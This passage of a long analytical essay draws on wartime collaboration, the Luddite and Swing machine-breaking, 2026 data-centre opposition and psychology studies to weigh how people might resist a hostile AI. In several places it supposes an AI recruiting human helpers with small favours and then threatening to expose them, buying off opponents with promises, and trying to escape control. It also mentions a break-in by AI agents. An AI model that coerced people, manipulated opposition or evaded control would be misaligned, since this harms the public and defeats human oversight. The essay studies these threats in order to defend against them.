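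Recorded minor offenses fell by 82 percent in 2025 and serious ones by 20 percent, but this doesn't show that the law deterred anyone. The difference is partly explained by investigators' decision to focus on serious cases. Offenses also enter the records when investigators learn of them, which may be long after they happened.

The courts also cannot reach most of the people they convict. In 2025 more than 80 percent of judgments for holding managerial or law enforcement posts under the occupation came from trials held without the defendant. People convicted this way have little to fear unless they return or Ukraine retakes the area. Harsher sentences would do little to deter people who expect Russia to stay.

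### Leaving collaborators a way back

Harsh penalties can also keep people collaborating. Someone who has already collaborated faces punishment if their own side wins, whether or not they stop. The penalty therefore gives them no reason to stop, and any further gain makes it worthwhile to continue.

Fear of punishment can also keep collaborators loyal, and armed groups have exploited this. According to Kalyvas, the Guatemalan army didn't arm its village militias until enough militiamen and guerrillas had killed each other that the militiamen could hardly change sides. In the Philippines, an American officer noticed that insurgents who had defected were especially keen to hunt down their former comrades, whose revenge they feared. In 1778 a British envoy to America remarked that the only friends Britain had there were people "absolutely ruined for us". An AI could trap its helpers in the same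 way, by drawing them in with a small favor and then threatening to expose them.

Suppose that a person who stops collaborating faces a smaller penalty, *s*, with the same chance of punishment. They will carry on only if

g + (1 − w)G > w × p × (S − s)

With the original figures and *s* = 20, collaborators gain nothing by quitting, so they carry on as long as they see any chance that the occupier will win. If *s* is 5, they quit once they think their own side has more than a 57 percent chance of winning. A full pardon lowers the threshold to 50 percent. The former collaborators among the Soviet partisans show that people will switch sides when the other side will take them.

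But people who know they can quit later and face little punishment have less reason not to start collaborating. Governments can limit this problem by setting a deadline, as Norway's decree of January 1942 did in effect, or by pardoning only those who give useful information or undo some of the damage. They also have to make the offer during the war. Dublin Review of Books' *Pétain's Gift* says that de Gaulle wanted the purge to spare most ordinary officials because France could not do without them. This leniency may have helped France recover, but an official who didn't know about it in 1942 had no extra reason to stop serving Vichy.

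Borms's career shows the risk of pardoning leaders who have not changed their minds, but most of the people in Ukraine's cases are in a different position. Someone who took a municipal job under occupation may now fear Ukraine's return and so have a personal stake in a Russian victory. Deputat and colleagues argue that the law stigmatizes people who lived under occupation and undermines the government's aim of reintegrating them. Ukraine's parliament has not agreed on how to change the law and seems unwilling to try until the heaviest fighting is over.

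In a conflict with an AI, some of the AI's early helpers would probably know things the defenders badly needed, such as which systems it could enter and who else was working for it. If those helpers expected the same sentence whether they talked or not, most would have little reason to come forward.

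## What the Luddites and other machine-breakers achieved

Threatening collaborators is one way to limit what a hostile AI could do. Another is to keep the technology out of workshops and farms, by law or by force. English workers tried force between 1811 and 1830, smashing thousands of knitting frames, looms and threshing machines. Those machines had no aims and recruited nobody, so operating one was not a betrayal of humanity. But the episode shows how well people can organize against a technology they see as a threat, and how far they will protect each other once the authorities offer money for the names of those involved.

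### The three Luddite risings

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, who was said to have smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. These knitting machines had by then been in use for well over a century. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes risings in three regions, each with different targets.

The first Luddite protests began fairly peacefully in Nottinghamshire in February 1811. Knitters in the village of Arnold took the jack-wires out of their employers' frames and left them in local churches as leverage. They wanted fair prices for their work, payment in cash rather than goods, and an end to hiring workers who had not served an apprenticeship. They also objected to "cut-ups", poor-quality goods made on extra-wide frames. When the employers refused, a crowd broke about 60 frames in one night. A public meeting then led to a promise to restore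 the old rates, and after a few more attacks the county was fairly quiet until trade worsened in the autumn. In November, attackers at Bulwell forced their way into an employer's house even though the defenders had shot one of them dead. They broke every wide frame and left the standard ones alone.

In Yorkshire, skilled men called croppers, who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth by hand, attacked the shearing frames that could replace them. The first attacks came near Huddersfield in February 1812. Within two weeks of the movement reaching Leeds, most shearing frames outside the largest mills were out of action, some because their owners had disabled them. The croppers then turned to the big mills. About 300 people wrecked one at Horbury on 9 April, but three nights later soldiers repelled an attack at Rawfolds, and two Luddites died. Some croppers then murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall,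 and the movement began raiding houses for weapons.

In Lancashire and Cheshire the main target was the power loom, but the campaign merged with food riots and radical politics, and crowds broke relatively few machines. Many participants were not weavers. *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution* (Horn, 2005) describes an attack on a steam-loom factory at Middleton in April 1812, in which five people died and 18 were wounded before a crowd of coal miners came back to finish the attack.

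### Oaths, rewards and silence

Most of the bands were small groups of men who already knew each other through work, family or the local pub. They blackened their faces or wore disguises, and signed their threats in the name of an imaginary "General Ludd". In the north, the authorities received reports of secret oaths and military drills on the moors. A magistrate's spy seized a letter from a "secretary to General Ludd senior" in Nottingham to a "General Ludd, junior" in Huddersfield. The letter suggests some contact between the regions, though hardly a central command.

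A secret committee of Nottingham officials and leading employers offered £2,000 for information leading to convictions. According to Hobsbawm's *The machine breakers* (1952), nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite, although plenty of small employers must have known who had broken their frames.

Fear of revenge could explain some of this silence, since the Luddites were armed and lived nearby. The same fear restrained informers in the civil wars Kalyvas studied. But there was also a good deal of sympathy for the machine-breakers. During an earlier campaign in Wiltshire in 1802, even farm workers refused to help put out fires on cloth manufacturers' property. In Rossendale, Lancashire, merchants and manufacturers passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them.

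One person could break this kind of local loyalty. After farm workers in East Anglia destroyed threshing machines in 1822, an accomplice testified against Noah Peak and George Fortis, two Waterloo veterans who had set fire to an official's stacks, and both men were hanged.

### The state's response

The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon's army in Portugal and Spain in 1808. Parliament also made frame-breaking punishable by death, when the maximum penalty had been 14 years' transportation to a penal colony. The new law came into force on 20 March 1812, when the attacks in the Midlands were already dying down, so their decline there is weak evidence that the threat of hanging worked. In smaller waves of attacks in the winter of 1812–13, in 1814 and in 1816, the Luddites destroyed a few hundred more frames.

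Horn reports that the courts hanged more than 30 Luddites in 1812 and 1813. They hanged 17 of them at York in January 1813, three for Horsfall's murder. By contrast, the Luddites and the rioters of 1830 together killed two people.

The physical damage was modest as well. In the first year, Luddites in the Midlands carried out at least 100 attacks and destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 frames, or 4 percent. Griffin thinks organized machine-breaking in the clothing trades ended partly because of the repression and partly because, in the north, it could not stop heavily mechanized factories. Even so, crowds in Lancashire broke about 1,000 power looms in three days in 1826.

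### Bargaining or blind hostility?

Hobsbawm argued that much of Luddism was "collective bargaining by riot", a way of putting pressure on employers when workers had few other ways to do so. He was replying to historians who had long treated the machine-breakers as desperate people lashing out at progress. A book published in 1950 still called Luddism "pointless" and "frenzied".

His best evidence concerns the practical problem of running a strike. Knitters worked in scattered villages, often on frames they rented from their employers, and they had no strike fund. If some of them stopped work, others could take their place. Nobody could work on a broken frame, so breaking it guaranteed the stoppage. Nottingham's town clerk wrote in an 1814 letter that knitters who owned their frames could hurt an employer just by withdrawing their labor, but that for those who rented, destroying the frames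 was perhaps the most effective method.

The threat could work even when nobody carried it out. In 1829 a leading colliery manager told a House of Lords committee that he did not think mine owners in the northeast could cut wages without risking the destruction of the mines and their machinery.

The attackers were also selective. In Lancashire in 1778–80 they spared spinning machines with 24 spindles or fewer, which people could use at home, and destroyed the larger ones made for factories. Many of the machines that later crowds attacked were not new. Farmers in West Sussex had been using threshing machines for nearly 40 years when labourers there began to smash them in 1830.

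Hobsbawm's account fits Nottinghamshire better than Yorkshire, where the croppers wanted to get rid of the shearing frame because it threatened to make their skill worthless. He accepted that some workers opposed new machines as such, but thought this opposition was surprisingly weak in practice.

Workers who break machines to get better terms have a reason to stop once they get them. A movement against AI with similar aims could be large and brave without being committed to keeping humans in control, and an AI or its owners could weaken it with concessions.

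### The Swing riots of 1830

Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income when it was done by hand. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, which left many laborers without work until spring.

In August 1830 about two dozen men in the Elham Valley in Kent began asking farmers to stop using their machines, and destroyed the machines of those who refused. The law allowed a sentence of seven years' transportation, but the court, partly out of fear of reprisals, sent the first offenders to jail for four days. Workers elsewhere took the short sentences to mean that the men had been in the right, and the attacks spread. Threatening letters were signed "Swing", and "Captain Swing" became the movement's imaginary leader.

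Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. Places near the Elham Valley had more incidents, as Granovetter's model of rioting would predict if people joined in after seeing others do so.

Some machine owners welcomed the rioters. An official in Hindon, in Wiltshire, reported that farmers were putting their machines in the open for crowds to break. Many magistrates advised farmers to give the machines up, and the home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to remind them that machines deserved the same legal protection as any other property. Small farmers could rarely afford a threshing machine and disliked competing with neighbors who had one. In 1822 a farmer named Goose had bribed men to break a threshing machine.

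The government answered with troops, mounted volunteers and special courts. Griffin gives totals of 1,976 cases, 644 prison sentences, 505 people transported to what is now Tasmania, and 19 executions. In the five counties with special courts, judges passed 227 death sentences but had only five carried out. (Caprettini and Voth put the number of death sentences at 252.)

### Did the machines cause the riots?

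Caprettini and Voth used farming surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers to identify threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without. Parishes had 0.31 riots on average, and each additional machine was associated with about 0.35 more after adjusting for population, distance from the first riots and other differences.

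This comparison could understate or overstate the effect of the machines. Farmers who expected trouble might have avoided buying them, which would hide part of the effect, while some other local problem might have encouraged both machines and riots. To get around this, Caprettini and Voth used differences in soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so clay should have reduced the number of machines without affecting unrest in any other way. Before 1830, parishes with heavy soil had seen neither more nor less unrest than others.

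A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.033 fewer recorded machines than one with none, and 0.214 fewer riots. If the machines explain the whole difference in riots, then the effect of one machine is

0.214 / 0.033 ≈ 6.5 riots

That looks implausibly large, possibly because the records are incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements. If the records included only about one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine would account for roughly 0.7 riots. The method also assumes that wheat-growing parishes did not differ in other ways that led to riots. The exact figure is therefore doubtful, but there is good evidence that the machines helped cause the unrest.

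The link was only about a third as strong in the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where people could leave for another job instead of fighting for the old one. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers used to keep animals. Opposition to the machines depended heavily on whether people had another way to make a living.

### What the machine-breakers won

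Griffin, Horn and Hobsbawm broadly agree on the main results, which the table sets out.

| Place and date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leicester, 1787 | Spinning machinery | Mechanized spinning apparently delayed for a generation |
| Wiltshire, 1802 | Machines for finishing cloth | Little used in most mills for several years, in some places until after 1815 |
| Nottinghamshire, 1811–12 | Stocking frames, especially wide ones | Higher wages and an end to cut-ups, both short-lived |
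| Yorkshire, 1812 | Shearing frames | Out of use for a short time |
| Southern England, 1830 | Threshing machines | Uncommon in many districts until about 1840; wage rises soon lost |

So the farm laborers, who were among the poorest and least organized of these groups, kept machines out the longest. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that areas with riots were slower to adopt new technology and to patent inventions for decades.

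The riots may not deserve all the credit, since farmers had plenty of cheap labor and the radical journalist William Cobbett argued in 1831 that threshing machines were not profitable. Hobsbawm admits that nobody can separate the effect of the attacks from that of the employers' own reluctance. The effects of machine-breaking seem to have lasted longest where owners could give in at little cost. Lancashire's cotton manufacturers had much more to gain from their looms, and they replaced the broken ones.

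### From riots to electoral reform

The Swing riots also affected national politics. Most of the riots happened between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the 1831 election was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 kilometers of each of the 244 English constituencies. Each riot raised the share of seats that went to pro-reform candidates by about 0.47 percentage points. The riots were unrelated to the 1830 results, so they probably did not just break out in places that already favored reform.

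The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which implies an increase of about 4.5 points. That is a third of the actual rise, from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, though Aidt and Franck say their estimate explains about half of it. Their other methods produced effects two to five times as large. In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that one of these larger estimates is a product of the statistical method, which ignored differences in how constituencies responded.

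Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. In March 1831, a month before the election, the House of Commons passed an early version of the bill by 302 votes to 301. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck found that rural riots did not clearly influence how members voted. Urban violence had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more.

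The laborers gained little from the reform. The act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent, but it did not give farm laborers the vote. If the riots helped to pass the act, they did so by frightening the property owners who held power into giving more property owners the vote.

### France's weaker state

In France, local officials sometimes took the workers' side. In 1785, two metalworkers from Liège brought to Saint-Étienne a new way of forging musket barrels that eliminated one step, and so one job. Local metalworkers drove the pair out, and the city government supported the expulsion. Over the next four years, workers there intervened at least seven times to keep out new machines or the foreigners who brought them.

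The most important French attacks came in 1789, during the Revolution. Horn argues that they had a greater effect than the English ones because French manufacturers could not count on the state to protect them. In England, a crowd destroyed James Hargreaves's first spinning jenny in 1767, and after another attack he set up again in Nottinghamshire, a county notorious for machine-breaking. Horn thinks a French manufacturer would have found his decision incomprehensible. With a revolution under way, fear of the crowd discouraged French owners from buying machines at all.

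France then went through 25 years of upheaval and war, which would have slowed investment even without machine-breaking. Still, the contrast suggests that the state's attitude mattered more than the machine-breakers' courage.

### Who sided with the machines

English manufacturers never ran short of people to buy, guard and run their machines. Women worked wide stocking frames for lower wages than men received, and farmers hired women and children to feed threshing machines. Hobsbawm notes that manufacturers usually brought in machines when trade was good and resistance was weak. By the time a slump made the hand workers desperate, other workers already depended on the machines for their wages. Property owners enrolled as special constables, and in 1822 a force of 250, mostly on horseback, put down the rising in part of Norfolk. Even Cobbett, a hero to many of the poor, had defended machinery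 in 1816 before changing his mind.

The people who sided with the mill owners wanted wages, profits or public order, and none of them thought they were helping machines against humans. Much the same is true of people who support data centers in today's disputes. The number who sided with the mill owners is therefore a poor guide to how many would side with an openly hostile AI. The state would also have far more reason to support machine-breakers than it had in 1812, unless the AI already controlled the state.

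In other respects a hostile AI would be harder to resist than a loom. The Luddites could hide among their neighbors because magistrates depended on informers, but an AI with access to phones and cameras might not need any. Unlike a stocking frame, an AI could also negotiate. In March 1811 a promise of better pay calmed most of Nottinghamshire's knitters until the autumn, and an AI could make such promises itself to whichever group it most needed to keep quiet.

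## The backlash against AI in 2025 and 2026

The Luddites' present-day counterparts have mostly worked through planning boards, ballot measures and courts. They mainly target data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. Data centers use a lot of land, electricity and water, and companies generally need local permission to build them. A few hundred determined residents can therefore have more influence over whether a data center is built than over almost anything else an AI company does.

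### Blocked, delayed and canceled projects

According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. That roughly matched the total for all of 2025. The count combines projects that ended for good with others that may still go ahead, though some news reports changed the wording to "delayed or canceled". In the second quarter, the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion. This was more than half of the large projects it had begun tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

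The company Relae uses a stricter measure, counting only projects that have stopped. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects worth about $64 billion in the third quarter, up from seven projects in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five.

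The two organizations count different things, so the drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition weakened over the summer. It can also be hard to tell why a developer gave up. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a planned data center in Wake County, North Carolina, whose developer blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction, though residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings.

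The number of opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, then only to 843 in the second quarter, when every state except Hawaii had at least one. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, have backed a coalition of 500 groups. In some places, rumors of a data center drew opponents before a developer had filed anything.

State and local officials have also begun to act early, adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a data center, according to *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, banned data centers. In Festus, Missouri, council members lost their seats after a dispute over one. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later approved a one-year pause on new projects, the first to cover a whole state.

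Data Center Watch also follows campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa, where people object to much the same things, including power and water use. A protest in Poland used robots to warn that AI and automation could take human jobs.

### Data centers in the midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers and favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They passed 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centers. Only voters in Harwood, North Dakota, went the other way, rejecting a review requirement for certain developments.

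These results probably overstate opposition in the country as a whole, because places where people were already upset were the most likely to hold a vote. Of the 41 measures, 21 were in Ohio and nine were non-binding. But opposition in Ohio goes well beyond the towns that voted. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

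Politico's *Poll* (2026) reports that 579 advertisements in close House, Senate and governor's races mentioned data centers, and nearly all were negative. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers".

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but it is hard to say how much AI contributed. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* credits opposition to data centers with a "huge impact" on the elections. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Brown might have won anyway in such a good year for Democrats. Politico's finding that 46 percent of Americans did not know where their own House candidate stood on data centers supports Transformer's view.

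### Pauses, bans and violence

Blocking a data center doesn't stop anyone from developing more powerful AI elsewhere, but other campaigns oppose the technology itself. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signers ranged from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton to the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon.

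Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress. President Trump, who has strongly supported data centers, could veto it.

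These campaigns come closer to defending human control than the data center disputes do, because their supporters object to what AI might become. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may have helped their case.

There has also been some violence. Someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, and there was an attack near the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The movement against AI condemned the violence. These two incidents are very weak evidence of the views of the hundreds of groups that work through petitions and public meetings.

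### What people object to

Most polls find that a majority of Americans would oppose a data center near them, but the size of the majority varies. The table compares Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, the Politico and Rasmussen polls, the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), and YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026).

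| Poll | Month in 2026 | Location of the data center | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | Local area | 71% |
| University of Virginia | June | Local area | 65% |
| YouGov | August | Own community | Nearly two-thirds |
| Politico | October | Within three miles of home | 50% |
| Rasmussen Reports | November | Local area | 57% |

The lower figures later in the year don't show that opposition has fallen. The University of Virginia let people answer "no opinion", for example, while nearly everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. Politico's polls are a better guide to the trend because Politico has asked about data centers since January, when only 28 percent were opposed. For comparison, 53 percent of people in Gallup's poll would oppose a nuclear power plant in their area.

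In April Gallup asked opponents of data centers to give their reasons in their own words. Half mentioned the resources the centers use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, including traffic, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers concerned AI itself.

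Electricity bills rank higher when people choose their concerns from a list. In a summer poll by Issues & Insights (2026), 37 percent said higher electricity costs would worry them most about a large data center nearby, and 21 percent chose the strain on the grid. One Wake County resident complained that utility customers, not the developer, would have to pay for the improvements a data center needed.

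Concern about jobs can lead people to support or oppose AI. Among those who wanted a local data center, 55 percent told Gallup that it would create jobs. But many people fear that the AI it runs will eliminate jobs elsewhere. The law firm WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Other opponents distrust the companies. Rogelberg mentions Republicans who object to a lack of transparency and to how a data center can change a place's identity.

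Some of these opinions may not be firm. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) found that few people said they knew a lot about data centers.

### How much of it is loyalty to humans?

Very little of the opposition to data centers seems to come from loyalty to humanity. A town worried about its water supply might object just as strongly to a bottling plant, and that objection would not be evidence of how its residents would treat a hostile AI.

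AI still plays some part in opposition to data centers. The University of Virginia asked more than 3,200 people how far five factors, including AI development, had influenced their view of a local data center. Close to 80 percent of opponents said that all five had played a part, but supporters gave the same answer about as often. People may also agree that a factor mattered when asked about it, even if they would never have brought it up. YouGov found that 51 percent of Americans think new data centers are bad for the country and 20 percent think they are good, so many people's objections go beyond their own neighborhood.

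The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. That concern could be about anything from fake videos to human extinction, so measuring how many people fear losing control of AI would require a separate question.

The University of Virginia also asked the 2,642 people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate they would need to support one. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent would need more than $1 million.

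If a company offered everyone in a county $10,000, support for a data center would in theory rise from about 17 percent of the people surveyed to about 59 percent, because half of the other 83 percent would accept the offer. The university estimates that this would cost $240 million in a county of median size. That is about a seventh of the average value of the projects that opponents disrupted in the first quarter, so some developers could perhaps afford it.

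Real offers might go better or worse than surveys suggest, since people can name a high price in a survey just to protest. In October, Trump urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" and wrote that unpopular data centers "have become extremely popular when a financial deal is struck".

Accepting money for a noisy building is not the same as betraying other people. Still, the 71 percent opposition to a local data center is weak evidence of how many people would refuse a hostile AI's offer. The 22 percent who would want more than a million dollars may be closer to unconditional opponents, although some of them may just be very concerned about water.

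### Opposing AI while using it

People have continued to take up AI during the backlash. In a separate survey, Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16 percent used it daily. If 53 percent of all adults used AI and 71 percent opposed a local data center, the smallest possible overlap would be

71 + 53 − 100 = 24

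At least 24 percent of adults would then be doing both. This is only a rough illustration, because the two surveys covered different populations at different times. The true overlap is probably larger, because many people also use AI outside work.

People can use AI and oppose it without contradicting themselves. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter gets the full benefit, and giving it up would not noticeably change their electricity bill. Voting against a nearby data center might help with the bill, and they could still use the chatbot, which can run on computers in another state. Others use AI because their employer expects them to.

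Attitudes to AI still make a difference. In Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, the public was almost evenly divided over a local data center, while people with a favorable view of AI supported one by 52 percent to 21. But most opponents have not had to give up anything they value to oppose data centers. In the trust game with bots, many players favored humans only until they saw how much they were losing by doing so, and opposition to AI might weaken similarly if it required sacrifices.

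### What the backlash could change

Opponents have so far stopped individual projects but not the industry's growth. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026. Data centers in the main American markets had a capacity of 10.9 gigawatts, with only 1.4 percent of it vacant. With so little spare capacity, a developer who loses in one county has a strong reason to try the next. Bousquin (2026), in *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums*, found in October that the largest technology companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects despite state restrictions.

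Even a large cut in computing power might do little to weaken a hostile AI. Losing a fifth would still leave it with most of the several hundred million copies that Karnofsky estimated. A delay could help more if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but companies might respond by building in countries with weaker rules.

Stricter laws could have a more lasting effect. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centers in the first six weeks of 2026, and *Voters’ data center backlash puts cities in the spotlight, experts say* (Lawrence, 2026) suggests that the November votes could lead to further state regulation. Many of the measures deal with electricity, water or where companies may build, and a law on cooling water will not help anyone detect an AI that is trying to escape control. A law that made operators register large data centers and prove they could shut them down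 quickly would be much more useful in a crisis, even if voters had supported it because of their utility bills.

The opposition groups might also help in a crisis. Their members already know each other and their local officials, and have acted together before. Many of them probably now have lower thresholds in Granovetter's model. Miquel Vila, the lead researcher at Data Center Watch, expects opponents to rely more on lawyers, which would add to their skills.

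But those skills suit disputes that last for months, and people might have only days to respond to a hostile AI. The groups also depend heavily on online petitions and social media, which such an AI might be able to disrupt. And if a rumor is enough to mobilize them, someone could spread a false one to do so.

### How it could split or backfire

Opposition to AI could become the cause of one party. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans told Gallup they would oppose a local data center, but 56 percent of Democrats were strongly opposed, compared with 39 percent of Republicans. A July poll in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* found a wider gap, with 53 percent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters opposing a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33 percent of Trump's.

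The campaign may have widened the divide. Democrats ran almost 80 percent of the advertisements mentioning data centers. Nearly half of Americans now see Republicans as the party more eager to build data centers, up from 38 percent in January. If people came to see warnings about AI as Democratic talking points, some Republicans might ignore a warning that was true.

The split is far from complete, however. AFP's *'We're not for sale'* (2026) describes the November votes as a sign that anger over AI had cut across political divides. Politicians from both parties have proposed statewide moratoriums, and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, supported a pause on construction. Trump has also shifted his tone. By September he had said that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor" (Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of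 data center projects*), but a month later he was recommending that developers pay them. If he turned against data centers altogether, as one Democratic strategist warned he might, many of his supporters could follow.

The backlash could also harden AI's supporters. Developers have begun to fight back in court, with some success, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. Kevin O'Leary, an investor backing a $100 billion project in Utah, claims that Chinese entities are funding national opposition groups. Experts told Rogelberg that there is little evidence for this and that the opposition is organic.

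None of this shows that supporters have become more willing to help an AI against humans. But people who believe that foreign agents or enemies of progress are behind the opposition have a reason to dismiss it. If an AI started behaving dangerously, they might at first mistake the warnings for another attempt to stop a data center.

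## Does a shared threat unite people?

The quarrel over data centers would matter much less if people dropped it as soon as an AI attacked them. Optimists expect people to do so, because a common enemy should make their differences look small. Psychologists have tested a mild version of this idea by reminding people of robots that might take their jobs, and the results conflict.

### Robots, jobs and prejudice

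Jackson and colleagues ran six studies with 3,312 people, expecting reminders of robots to strengthen panhumanism and so reduce prejudice. In the second study, some participants read a short article called "Robots: Here to Stay?", about robots taking more and more human jobs. Others read "Robots: Just a Fad?", which called rising automation largely a myth. Both groups then answered questions about immigrants and about people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation.

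The researchers dropped 75 people who misremembered the article they had read, which left 323. On average, readers of the first article named 0.38 groups out of four as unwelcome neighbors, compared with 0.59 among readers of the second. Readers of the first article also said fewer of the groups made them anxious about the future (12 percent against 17). Both differences are small (*d* = 0.22).

The *p*-values were 0.048 and 0.044. A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the articles had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. Even if the true effects are exactly as large as those observed, a repeat with the same number of people would get a *p*-value below 0.05 on either measure only about half the time. On a third measure, resentment of immigrants, the *p*-value was 0.09. The study also had no neutral article, so the reassuring article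 may have increased prejudice while the worrying one had no effect.

In the third study, 599 people rated the same four groups as potential doctors, managers, politicians, military commanders and partners for their children. Those who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" scored the human groups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. That could be panhumanism, but the human groups may have scored higher simply because people were comparing them with a robot.

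In the fourth study, an economic game, 729 participants imagined being the treasurer of a future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers, whose photographs they saw one at a time. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When some of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. The change was small compared with the $100 each worker would have received in an even split, but it was unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.02). The gap between Asian and White workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, though that could have been chance. Nobody received the bonuses, so participants did not have to give up any money to treat workers equally.

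If panhumanism explains these results, reminders of robots should make people feel closer to humanity, and that closeness should reduce prejudice. The fifth study supported only the first prediction. Participants wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, breakfast or an anxious moment. Those who wrote about robots counted about one more human group, out of 12, as belonging with themselves than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced overall. Jackson and colleagues suspect that sampling error or a distracting task explains why prejudice did not differ.

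The sixth study, which had 607 participants and used a simpler measure, found more panhumanism and ratings of other groups that were about 5 points warmer out of 100. The effect was similar for White, Black and Hispanic participants. The average effect across the pooled results was *d* = 0.26. Since one team ran all six studies and several effects were close to the limit of what the studies could detect, replications by other researchers would be valuable.

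*Concerns About Automation and Negative Sentiment Toward Immigration* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion from 12 studies with 31,581 people. Seven of the studies used American and European data from 1986 to 2017. The more people thought automation harmed workers, the more negatively they viewed immigrants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears*, this held after adjusting for political ideology and for worries about other threats to jobs, such as companies moving work overseas. In the last study, participants decided what percentage of different kinds of workers a company should lay off. They chose to lay off more immigrants when the company was adopting new technology than when it was restructuring.

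In three studies described in Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear*, Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at MIT, told people about the jobs that automation could eliminate. This didn't change their views on immigration or trade, or increase their support for retraining programs.

### What could reconcile them

Jackson and colleagues also found that, across 37 countries, those that had automated fastest over 42 years tended to have larger increases in open prejudice. Rising unemployment partly explained this pattern. They suggest that the effect of automation depends on what people picture. A humanoid robot in a factory looks like a member of another group, which makes humans seem alike. A self-checkout counter looks like a change in the economy, and it may lead people to think about who else wants the remaining jobs. People who don't realize automation took their job may also blame foreigners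 for it.

The decision people face probably matters too. In the layoff experiment, someone had to lose a job, and the threat of automation made participants more likely to lay off immigrants. In the treasurer's community, everyone had a job and a basic salary, and only the bonuses varied.

Zhang's result is easier to reconcile with the other findings. Opinions about immigration policy are often long-standing, and a reminder that moves people's ratings by a fifth of a standard deviation may not change those opinions.

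A hostile AI would plainly be an outsider, like the robot, but an attack that cut off electricity or food would also make people compete for what was left, as at the checkout counter. They might share generously in the first few days but turn on foreigners after several weeks of shortage. Experiments that take a few minutes can't show how long the generosity would last.

### When the rival is human

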